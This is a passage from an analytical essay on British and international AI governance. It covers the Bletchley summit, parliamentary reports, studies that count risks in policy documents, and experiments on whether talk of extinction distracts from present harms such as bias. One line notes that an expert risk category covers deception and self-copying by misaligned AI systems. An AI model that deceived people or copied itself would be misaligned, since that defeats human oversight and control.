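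The other four tables discussed what companies, governments, the international community and scientists should do. Michelle Donelan, the minister who had signed the white paper's foreword, chaired the one on companies. According to the UK government, the participants concluded that company policies "don't replace the need for governments to set standards and regulate". Her government had put off doing this.

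The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. One paragraph lists fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy among the issues that need attention, and describes them all as "critically important". The next says that the most capable models, known as frontier models, could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries mostly welcomed work already under way elsewhere on the first group of issues, but for frontier models they agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks, support a research network and meet again.

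The Bletchley Declaration was not binding, but its warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" appears word for word in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, on which negotiators reached a deal five weeks later. Most of the recital follows the G7's Hiroshima code, but this phrase probably came from Bletchley. If so, the summit's warning about losing control of AI entered European law but not British law.

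### The protest letter

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. The Trades Union Congress and two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, organised the letter, and Amnesty International was among the signatories. They objected that the summit was closed, gave technology companies a prominent place and concentrated on remote existential risks. They thought it should have included people such as workers an algorithm might dismiss and borrowers it might profile by postcode.

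Some of the same critics had already objected to the word "frontier". In July 2023 four AI companies launched an industry body and defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, called this "an undefinable moving-target term" and said it kept existing models out of regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The British organisers used a wider definition, covering models that "match or exceed" the best available, which included GPT-4 but not ordinary hiring software.

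The signatories were right that frontier models received a larger share of attention than discrimination. Sunak made AI one of the main subjects of his premiership and devoted most of that effort to frontier models. The signatories had less evidence that this reduced the total attention discrimination received. If nobody had worried about frontier models, there would most likely have been no summit, rather than a summit about bias.

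### The Lords' judgement

In February 2024 the House of Lords communications and digital committee reached a similar conclusion to the protesters, that policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. In its report, *Large language models*, the committee judged that existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within ten. It wanted the government to keep monitoring them, but thought that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and should not distract ministers from more immediate problems.

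The committee, a cross-party group with no stake in the dispute, was making the displacement claim, but its priorities only partly matched those of AI ethics. It was worried about cyberattacks, terrorism, child abuse images and disinformation, and it gave copyright its own chapter. It also wanted ministers to pay more attention to economic opportunities. A government could follow most of this advice and still do very little about discrimination.

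The peers didn't want to abandon catastrophic risk either. They recommended compulsory tests for high-risk models because they thought it naive to rely on promises from a few companies. A committee of MPs soon supplied evidence for this view. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee found that some developers had not given the AI Safety Institute, the taskforce's successor, access to their models before release, despite the agreement at Bletchley.

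### Seoul, Paris and a new name

The word "safety" became less prominent at the summits after Bletchley. Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where leaders signed a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive AI" and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks from their models. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, a year later, the AI Impact Summit. The Paris statement, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, used some of the vocabulary of AI ethics. But the hosts were also competing for investment, and none of these texts required anyone to test a system for bias.

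About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain, by then under Keir Starmer's Labour government, refused. The British government said it agreed with much of the text, but that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. This amounted to a complaint that Paris had moved too far from the concerns of Bletchley.

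Three days after the summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and a new team would work with the Home Office on crimes including fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the government set up the institute in 2023, it gave "techniques to analyse training data for bias" as an example of what staff might develop, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*.

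This is the clearest case in Britain of officials dropping discrimination while keeping catastrophic risk. The institute was also giving more attention to fraud and child abuse images, which are present harms, so the government was separating crime and national security from everything else, rather than future dangers from present ones. Bias counted as neither and was dropped, much as it was in Washington, where the American institute lost the word "safety" from its name in June.

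The British institute kept working on the problems that AI safety researchers care about most. In January 2026 a minister told Parliament that the institute was looking for ways to build systems "aligned with human values", according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026).

### The bill that never came

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In evidence published by UK Parliament, a witness to its human rights committee complained that the government had described the scope of its planned bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with systems like ChatGPT. If Parliament had passed such a bill, it would have legislated on AI safety but not on AI ethics, giving supporters of the displacement claim a strong British example.

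The government never introduced it. The same witness noted that ministers had published a plan for increasing the use of AI, which contained little about reducing risks and no mention of human rights. In early 2026 ministers told both communities that new laws were unnecessary. In January one minister said that voluntary cooperation had let the institute test more than 30 models and was "the best way to proceed". A month later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that equality, data protection and human rights law already applied to AI (reported in the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

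Parliament did legislate on one present harm, sexual deepfakes. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it a crime to share them without consent, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it a crime to create them. The 2025 act also loosened the limits on making important decisions about people entirely by computer, the subject AI ethics researchers had studied longest. It kept safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

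### Two committees, two lists of gaps

*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, is largely about discrimination, privacy and people's ability to get redress. Its examples include software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect black and minority ethnic people. ProPublica had made the same complaint about COMPAS ten years earlier. The committee called for an AI bill that would ban some uses, require advance approval for others, and create a single regulator with power to punish those who break the rules. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee also pointed out that the AI Security Institute had no statutory power.

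Two months later, a second committee started with safety instead. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's AI safety framework. For example, the state has no legal power to see a model before its release or to halt its deployment, and companies have no duty to report incidents. But the committee also recommended a digital rights framework with protections and remedies for individuals.

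Both committees had members from the three largest parties, and both wanted duties on developers as well as on the businesses that use their products. Neither treated the other's subject as a distraction. This supports the coexistence claim, at least for Parliament's debate about AI, although select committees can only recommend laws.

### Burnham's four principles

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. In September he told the UN General Assembly that Britain would act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles on frontier AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. At the time, Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to stay under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to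 back international call for tougher AI rules*). In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

On 30 November, Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He was giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the MPs who chair other committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles that Burnham wants the G20 countries to adopt in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. Under the first, people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Under the second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts should be able to check developers'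 work. The fourth is that AI should serve good purposes, such as medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The first principle is the central concern of AI safety. People in both communities have asked for versions of the second and third. None of the four principles mentions discrimination, and Burnham, unlike the organisers of the Bletchley summit, did not name another process that would deal with it.

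Andy Burnham said he was acting on advice from the AI Security Institute. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of part of the session, he quotes a letter the institute had just sent him. Its staff believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham credited Sunak with founding the institute. Three years later, although it had no legal powers, it had helped to put loss of control at the top of the agenda of a prime minister from a different party. AI ethics has had no comparable body in Whitehall since the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation lost its board and was renamed.

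This kind of influence had still not produced a law. Burnham's government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Days after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham thought AI had probably made possible, the government did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. It would require a water company to report a serious attack within 24 hours, but would not require a developer to report that the attackers had used its model.

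## Counts of risks across many policy documents

Famous laws may not be typical of what governments write about AI, because laws become famous when people fight over them. Several research teams have instead counted how often each risk appears in a large set of policy documents. Each team chooses the documents, a list of risks, and how much a document must contain about a risk for that risk to count. People or a language model then check each document against the list.

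The result can depend on whether researchers count mentions of a risk or legal duties to address it. Suppose a bill's preamble condemns biased hiring software, but the bill only requires developers to test whether their models can help someone make a pathogen. A count of mentions would include both discrimination and weapons, while a count of duties would include only weapons. Across a hundred such bills, counting mentions would make discrimination look well covered, even though none of the bills would require anyone to address it.

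### A thousand documents and 24 risks

The largest count is by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which sorts the AI risks in published lists into 24 types, and CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy helped launch. It uses documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, bills and standards. For the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues compared five language models with six human reviewers on just six documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, according to CSET, used it to rate more than 950. CSET's April 2026 update, also titled *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, covers more than 1,000.

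The five risks covered by the most documents were security flaws in AI systems, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five covered by the fewest were the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The Initiative's written findings name only these ten of the 24 risks. Discrimination and AI pursuing its own goals are both among the other 14, so the findings don't show which gets more coverage.

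Governance failure probably doesn't belong in the top five, because an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned that the model had misunderstood the term. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that research papers from both communities address two of the other four risks, opacity and unreliability. The count therefore suggests that lawmakers write most about subjects the two communities have little reason to fight over.

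The documents also rarely single out frontier models. The MIT AI Risk Initiative notes that most refer to AI systems or AI models in general. In the pilot, real estate was among the least-covered sectors, although tenant screening is a standard example of algorithmic discrimination.

These counts reflect American proposals more than enacted law. Most of the documents come from the US federal government. The great majority are laws or bills meant to be legally binding, but Congress and other bodies had enacted only 43 per cent of these, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Another 46 per cent were defunct, and the rest were still proposals. The model also tended to classify a risk as covered wherever a document used the language of governance, and the Initiative had not finished validating its method.

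### What Congress enacted

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by Narayanan and Subbu Rathinam (2025), covers 147 documents drawn from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, and leaves out bills that failed. Congress has passed no general AI law, and most of the documents are parts of the annual defence acts. One allows grants for teaching school cadets subjects that include AI, and another requires the Coast Guard to assess unmanned vessels.

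AGORA has its own list of risks, which doesn't match MIT's 24 types. The most common risks in the enacted texts were security, reliability and safety, in that order. "Safety" here means preventing harm to people, property or the environment. It covers both military systems that must work without GPS and a review of defences against biological attacks that use AI. Texts on violations of rights were mostly about deepfakes and other online abuse, not hiring or housing.

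Few of the enacted texts set requirements for AI systems. Congress more often commissioned studies or funded research, and it did so more often than it addressed any risk.

Security probably tops this list because Congress passes a defence act every year and very few other laws on AI. The AI safety concerns that the armed forces share, such as biological weapons, had an advantage over discrimination, as they have in the White House's policies since 2025.

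### Eighteen state reports

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from committees that states had set up to study AI. At the time, 31 states had set up committees, and 18 of the committees had published reports, which ran from 5 to 100 pages. The paper recorded every risk that a report explicitly described as a risk, so a warning that personal data might leak counted, but a statement that privacy is important did not. The paper sorted the risks into MIT's 24 types and compared the reports with the 65 research documents from which MIT had compiled its list.

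None of the state reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals, which appeared in 48 per cent of the research documents. Unfair discrimination appeared in 61 per cent of the reports and 63 per cent of the research documents. Fifty per cent of the reports, but only 17 per cent of the research documents, mentioned systems that work worse for some groups than others, the problem that *Gender Shades* made famous.

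Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm appeared in 57 per cent of the research. Migineishvili and colleagues give the figure for state reports as 13 per cent in their text and 16 per cent in their table. Only the table can be right, because there were 18 state reports, and two would be 11.1 per cent and three 16.7 per cent. A single report changes any of the state-report percentages by more than five percentage points.

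The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. MIT picked the research documents because they list AI risks, whereas the committees also had to consider jobs, schools and government services, so we should expect most risks to appear less often in the committees' reports. Discrimination appeared almost as often in the reports as in the research documents, but AI pursuing its own goals did not appear in the reports at all.

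This is some of the best evidence against the displacement claim. All but one of the reports date from 2023 or later, when the risk of extinction was in the news, and the committees still wrote about bias. Thakur works at the Center for Democracy and Technology, whose Brussels office had complained that the first draft of Europe's Code of Practice favoured theoretical safety risks. The American states had the opposite imbalance.

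The committees wrote about bias but committed to little. Connecticut's recommended a permanent advisory committee, and Vermont's recommended no new AI regulations for the time being. Migineishvili and colleagues also scored from 0 to 2 how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and the risks in each of nine areas. For government services, the 18 reports together earned 30 of 36 possible points on benefits and 21 on risks. Of the 35 outside participants who advised New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies and three from civic groups.

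The reports are also a poor guide to later laws. California's 2023 report did not cover AI pursuing its own goals, but in 2025 the state enacted SB 53, its law on catastrophic risk.

### Words that fade or change meaning

A count over time can test displacement more directly by showing whether one subject shrinks as another grows. In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani searched the EU's official database for 15 phrases, such as "Fair AI" and "Safe AI", and collected more than 500 documents from January 2018 to April 2025. "Trustworthy AI" was by far the most common phrase, appearing in 149 documents, while "Ethical AI" appeared in 53. "Ethical AI", "Fair AI" and "Explainable AI" were most frequent between about 2020 and 2022, then levelled off or declined slightly.

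"Ethical AI" peaked in 2021, two years before the open letters, and "Safe AI" never took its place, appearing in a few documents every year from 2019 onwards. This is evidence against attributing the decline to the extinction debate, as someone who believes the displacement claim might.

Deoda and Natani suggest that officials folded the narrower terms into "Trustworthy AI". This is plausible, since the EU's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI included fairness and non-discrimination among their seven requirements. The 15 search phrases also left out "fundamental rights", which the AI Act protects, and "systemic risk". A search like this can therefore miss the most important duties on either side. It also counts documents that criticise an idea the same way as those that support it.

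Popular phrases did not necessarily make it into law. Only about 15 to 20 per cent of the documents that mentioned "Trustworthy AI" were of a type that Deoda and Natani class as binding. Even that figure is too high, because their binding category includes proposals for directives, which have no legal force.

The same word can also mean different things in different places. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, examined which words appear near "safety" in EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and scored each pair of words by how much more often the two appeared together than chance would predict:

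score = ln [p(both) ÷ (p(first) × p(second))] ÷ −ln p(both)

Here p is the share of windows that contain the word or the pair. Suppose "safety" and "health" each appear in 10 per cent of windows. If they appeared together only as often as chance predicts, both would be in 1 per cent of windows and the score would be 0. If both appear in 5 per cent, the score is ln 5 ÷ −ln 0.05, or about 0.54. Two words that only appear together score 1.

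In the EU texts, the word most closely tied to "safety" was "health" (a score of 0.52). In the US texts it was "robustness" (0.38), followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, where the word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, it was "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the name "safety". The EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to improve, and China as part of the infrastructure of a stable society.

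That conclusion goes further than the word scores can support. Governments can emphasise different things and still understand one another, and the United States and China have since agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents. But the scores confirm that use of the word "safety" is not a reliable sign of the AI safety community's influence. In each of the three sets of texts, none of the five words most closely associated with "safety" refers to extinction or loss of control.

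### The risks that experts rank highest

If lawmakers followed expert opinion, the best-covered risks would be the ones experts consider most serious. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about the same 24 types of risk in late 2025. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings.

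The experts expected the most severe harm over the next five years from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics (companies or states racing one another), weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. The table compares their choices with the two counts based on the same list of risks.

| Risk | MIT and CSET's documents | State reports | Research documents | In experts' top five |
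|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security flaws in AI systems** | Top five | 16% | 37% | No |
| **Lack of robustness** | Top five | 22% | 56% | No |
| **Loss of privacy** | Top five | 44% | 59% | No |
| **Lack of transparency** | Top five | 50% | 33% | No |
| **Unfair discrimination** | Middle 14 | 61% | 63% | No |
| **AI pursuing its own goals** | Middle 14 | 0% | 48% | No |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | Middle 14 | 11% | 25% | Yes |
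| **Competitive dynamics** | Middle 14 | 5% | 19% | Yes |
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | Middle 14 | 16% | 57% | Yes |
| **False information** | Middle 14 | 44% | 37% | Yes |
| **Concentration of power** | Bottom five | 16% | 41% | Yes |

None of the experts' top five risks is among the five that MIT and CSET found were covered most. This is weak evidence of neglect, because two lists of five drawn at random from 24 risks would have nothing in common about 27 per cent of the time. Concentration of power is a clearer case of neglect, because the experts put it near the top and few documents cover it.

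The experts' list doesn't show that either community was right. It includes neither discrimination nor AI pursuing its own goals. However, the definition of dangerous capabilities covers deception and self-copying by misaligned systems, so that item may partly reflect the experts' fear of losing control. Concentration of power, which is on the list, is closer to Meredith Whittaker's complaint about a "handful of corporations" than to anything in the extinction statement.

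The experts' probabilities warrant more caution than their rankings. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards were introduced. If those risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all 18 catastrophes would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or about 15 per cent. The risks overlap, so the chance would be higher, but it still seems likely that some experts assigned small probabilities to too many risks.

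"Catastrophe" was also a broad category that included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and the collapse of democracy worldwide. Saeri and colleagues admit that these may not be equally bad. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Concentration of power and environmental harm are also among the risks that the fewest policy documents cover.

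Lawmakers may have good reasons to depart from this ranking. Privacy is easier to regulate than an international race, because countries already have privacy laws and regulators, while no single legislature can stop a race. In Lake's comparison of the EU consultation with the AI Act, the ideas that survived best were likewise those that drafters could turn into a duty. The Delphi study and the MIT count share several authors and a list of risks, so they are not fully independent.

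### Counting duties instead of mentions

A stricter method gives a document more credit for what it requires than for what it mentions. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, used this method to score laws and policies from 0 to 3 on each of 29 risks. A document got 0 for a risk it didn't mention, at most 1 for a mention in a preamble, 2 for specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 for provisions with audits, penalties or other enforcement. The invented bill that deplored biased hiring software but required only tests of whether AI helps with pathogens would get 1 for discrimination and at least 2 for weapons.

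Migineishvili and colleagues counted any mention of a risk, however brief, so their figures for the state reports can't show which risks the rules in force cover. Officials can mention discrimination constantly while the detailed rules deal with something else, as happened when the EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems but kept those for AI models.

The counts favour the weaker version of the outside-politics claim. Most of what Congress enacted was in defence acts, companies supplied more than half of New Jersey's outside advisers, and state committees wrote more about AI's benefits than its risks. The counts also fit the coexistence claim, but they barely test it, because committees that never discussed loss of control can't show whether discussing it would have changed their interest in bias. Their silence would fit the obstruction claim if critics had made the subject disreputable,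 but it would fit equally well if officials were thinking about schools and benefit offices. The committees weren't asked why they left it out in any of these studies.

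## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

Counting documents cannot show how much state committees would have written about bias if extinction had not been in the news. Randomised experiments can get closer to an answer, at least for ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three such experiments, with 10,800 people altogether.

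### Five headlines each

Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

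Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In Study 1 they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3 they used all three ratings.

The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, a few results will look significant by luck, so they adjusted their P-values. An adjusted value below 0.05 usually counts as significant. The table shows how ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines, compared with the control group.

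| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI's capability to cause existential risks** | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| **AI's capability to cause existential risks** | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| **AI's capability to cause existential risks** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate risks** | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
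| **AI's capability to cause immediate risks** | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| **AI's capability to cause immediate risks** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| **Likelihood of immediate risks** | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| **Likelihood of immediate risks** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| **Impact of immediate risks** | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| **Impact of immediate risks** | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

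The headlines made people somewhat more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. Participants in Study 3 still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. People rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

The article's title is a little stronger than its results justify. One of the seven estimates for immediate risks is a fall that narrowly missed statistical significance. If that fall were real, some readers would have come to see bias and misinformation as less serious beside extinction, roughly in line with the displacement claim. Study 3 was larger and did not repeat the result. By a rough calculation from the published figures, its estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4 on a ten-point scale, so any such distraction is probably small.

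The experiments also do not establish that talk of extinction increases concern about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says they show that it clearly raises concern about immediate risks. Study 1 did find an increase, but the smaller increase in Study 3 was not significant after adjustment.

By 2024, the control group had also lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of five more headlines rather than the whole debate. Participants read the headlines and answered questions in the same survey, so the results provide little evidence about the effects of months of coverage.

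A commenter on *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* asked the opposite question, whether talk of present harms reduces concern about extinction. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study read only about immediate risks, but the effect sizes the researchers discuss are for the headlines about existential risk. To test the obstruction claim, a study would have to show people different headlines, in which experts dismiss extinction as hype, and then ask those readers whether they support a law like SB 1047.

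### Searches and followers after spring 2023

Grunewald (2023) had already looked for signs of distraction outside the laboratory, in *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. Grunewald worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the AI safety side. The post compares the months before and after spring 2023, when the open letters and Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google put extinction in the news.

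Grunewald's main policy example of continued attention to present harms is President Biden's executive order. Joy Buolamwini, who had argued that autumn that talk of extinction displaces such attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, privacy technology, election interference and deepfakes between June and November. These bills are weaker evidence than the order because introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort. Grunewald counts the Bletchley summit as some evidence that displacement does occur.

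AI ethics advocates gained Twitter followers at least as fast during the extinction debate as before it. Meredith Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, all had sudden jumps in followers around that time or just after. The debate evidently gave its critics an audience, but it's less clear that the audience came for their work on present harms. Someone might have followed Bender for her response to the pause letter without reading anything about hiring software.

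The search data are more useful. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" both rose after the spring, but ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore used a simple causal model with three parts:

- General interest in AI raises interest in extinction.
- General interest in AI also raises interest in other AI topics, such as algorithmic bias.
- Interest in extinction may itself raise or lower interest in those topics.

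Suppose people search for AI equally often in two weeks, but in the second week they search more for extinction and less for algorithmic bias. In the model, the rise in searches for extinction explains the drop in searches for bias. This inference is valid only if nothing else affects searches for both subjects. A Senate hearing about extinction and stolen songs would lead people to search for both, and the model's results would wrongly show one interest as the cause of the other.

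When interest in extinction rises by one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, interest in copyright falls by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations (95 per cent interval: −0.44 to −0.10). Interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, Buolamwini's organisation, rises by an estimated 0.3 (0.06 to 0.49). Both effects are modest, since a rise of 0.3 would take a topic from a typical week to about its 62nd percentile. The interval includes zero for ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations tested.

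Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations over the period, so the negative estimate means that they would have risen even more without the extinction debate. A before-and-after comparison would miss this kind of loss of attention. But copyright is a poor example, because most searches for the word have nothing to do with AI, as Grunewald acknowledges. The estimate for "AI ethics" is also slightly negative, at −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02), although Grunewald names only copyright as a possible exception to the general finding.

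As a check, Grunewald tested whether interest in extinction raised interest in AI safety advocates, as it surely should. The estimated rise was only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Time* essay calling for a shutdown of AI development was in the news that spring. For the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, it was a fall of 0.1. A method that barely detects such an obvious effect could easily miss a real fall in interest in algorithmic bias.

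Grunewald says the model is not accurate and that each piece of evidence is weak alone. Grunewald also looks at grants and environmental politics, and concludes only that distraction had probably not happened by the end of 2023. Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on Grunewald's post to reject the displacement claim, so their point about search interest is not separate evidence.

### What newspapers covered

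Extinction took up little of the news coverage of AI harms, which suggests that it did not crowd out other risks there. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort 16,312 English-language articles that mentioned harm from AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2 per cent of the articles, discrimination and bias in 13.0 per cent, privacy in 13.6 per cent and economic harms in about 25 per cent. An article could count under several headings.

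The model often put impacts under different headings than the human coders did, so the exact percentages are doubtful. The sample also leaves out most articles behind paywalls. More importantly, the study pools almost three years of news, so it can't show whether discrimination received less coverage in the spring of 2023. It does show that extinction did not dominate coverage of AI's harms over the period as a whole.

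The same researchers' *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) shows why coverage of "discrimination" is hard to interpret. In the United States, right-wing outlets covered discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 per cent of their articles on AI's harms, against 24.9 per cent for left-wing outlets. But the right-wing articles included complaints that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. The left-wing articles included reports of mortgage programs turning down applicants of colour and of police arresting a pregnant woman because of a false facial-recognition match. The complaints about Gemini and chatbots prepared readers much better for the order on "woke AI" than for an audit of hiring software.

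In a small study of Swedish newspapers, *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) read every opinion piece they could find that was really about AI, 74 in all, published up to October 2023. Thirty-one were mainly about short-term risks, 11 were about long-term or existential risks, and 32 were not about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT's release, but warnings about short-term risks increased more.

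In Sweden, at least, present harms got more space after pieces about existential risk began to appear, but the numbers are small. A few academics wrote most of the 11 pieces about existential risk, and one mathematician wrote four of them. Politicians wrote none, and mostly didn't write about risk at all. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written two of the 74 pieces in the study, including one whose headline translates roughly as "Scare stories about AI hide the real problems", and her colleagues classified both.

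### What legislators discussed

Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared legislative debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland, and found that legislators in all four talked about AI far more after ChatGPT. Attention to both kinds of risk could therefore have grown, as the coexistence claim predicts, but the overall increase does not show how legislators divided the extra time.

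Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that the main narratives about AI stayed stable through ChatGPT's release and the adoption of the AI Act. Their study is summarised in *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by CAIS, a German research institute unconnected with the Center for AI Safety. The Parliament had already discussed discrimination in some detail, and *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analyses what members said about it in the hearings of a special committee on AI. Stable narratives are hard to reconcile with the idea that extinction came to dominate the discussion. But the Parliament's rules on general-purpose models changed a great deal in the same years, so narratives are an incomplete guide to drafting.

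Companies may have taken up more of the US Senate's time than either the AI ethics or the AI safety community did. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including those with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. According to Leach, the 21 witnesses spoke "overwhelmingly" for the technology industry. Two hearings were about present harms, one to journalism and the other from election deepfakes, but none was about discrimination.

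Legislators seem happy to raise all their concerns about AI at once when they have enough time. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, describes a House roundtable that April at which members worried about federal workers giving chatbots sensitive data, pornographic fakes, military systems that might refuse to fire, and AI's capacity for destruction. The members weren't writing a bill, so they didn't have to choose between these concerns.

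### From readers to committees

A survey participant can rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten, but a committee with one afternoon left before a deadline can't hear bills on both. Talk of extinction could therefore leave public concern about present harms unchanged and still reduce the attention those harms get in committee or in drafting. Opinion polls would not detect this, because most voters could still care about biased hiring software while a chairman gives the afternoon to frontier models.

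Arvind Narayanan made a similar distinction when he responded to the Zurich experiments, separating the effect on individual opinions from the effect on the coalitions that influence policy. He thought neither effect had occurred, and said he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. His example for the coalitions was Biden's order, from which he thought both communities had benefited. That order is a good example, but 17 months later Europe's experts took discrimination off their mandatory list, which they could do without anyone changing their opinion of discrimination.

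Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention still open. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil argue in *AI going rogue?* (2025) that speculation about existential risk hinders the regulation of AI's harms. No one seems to have independently replicated the experiments.

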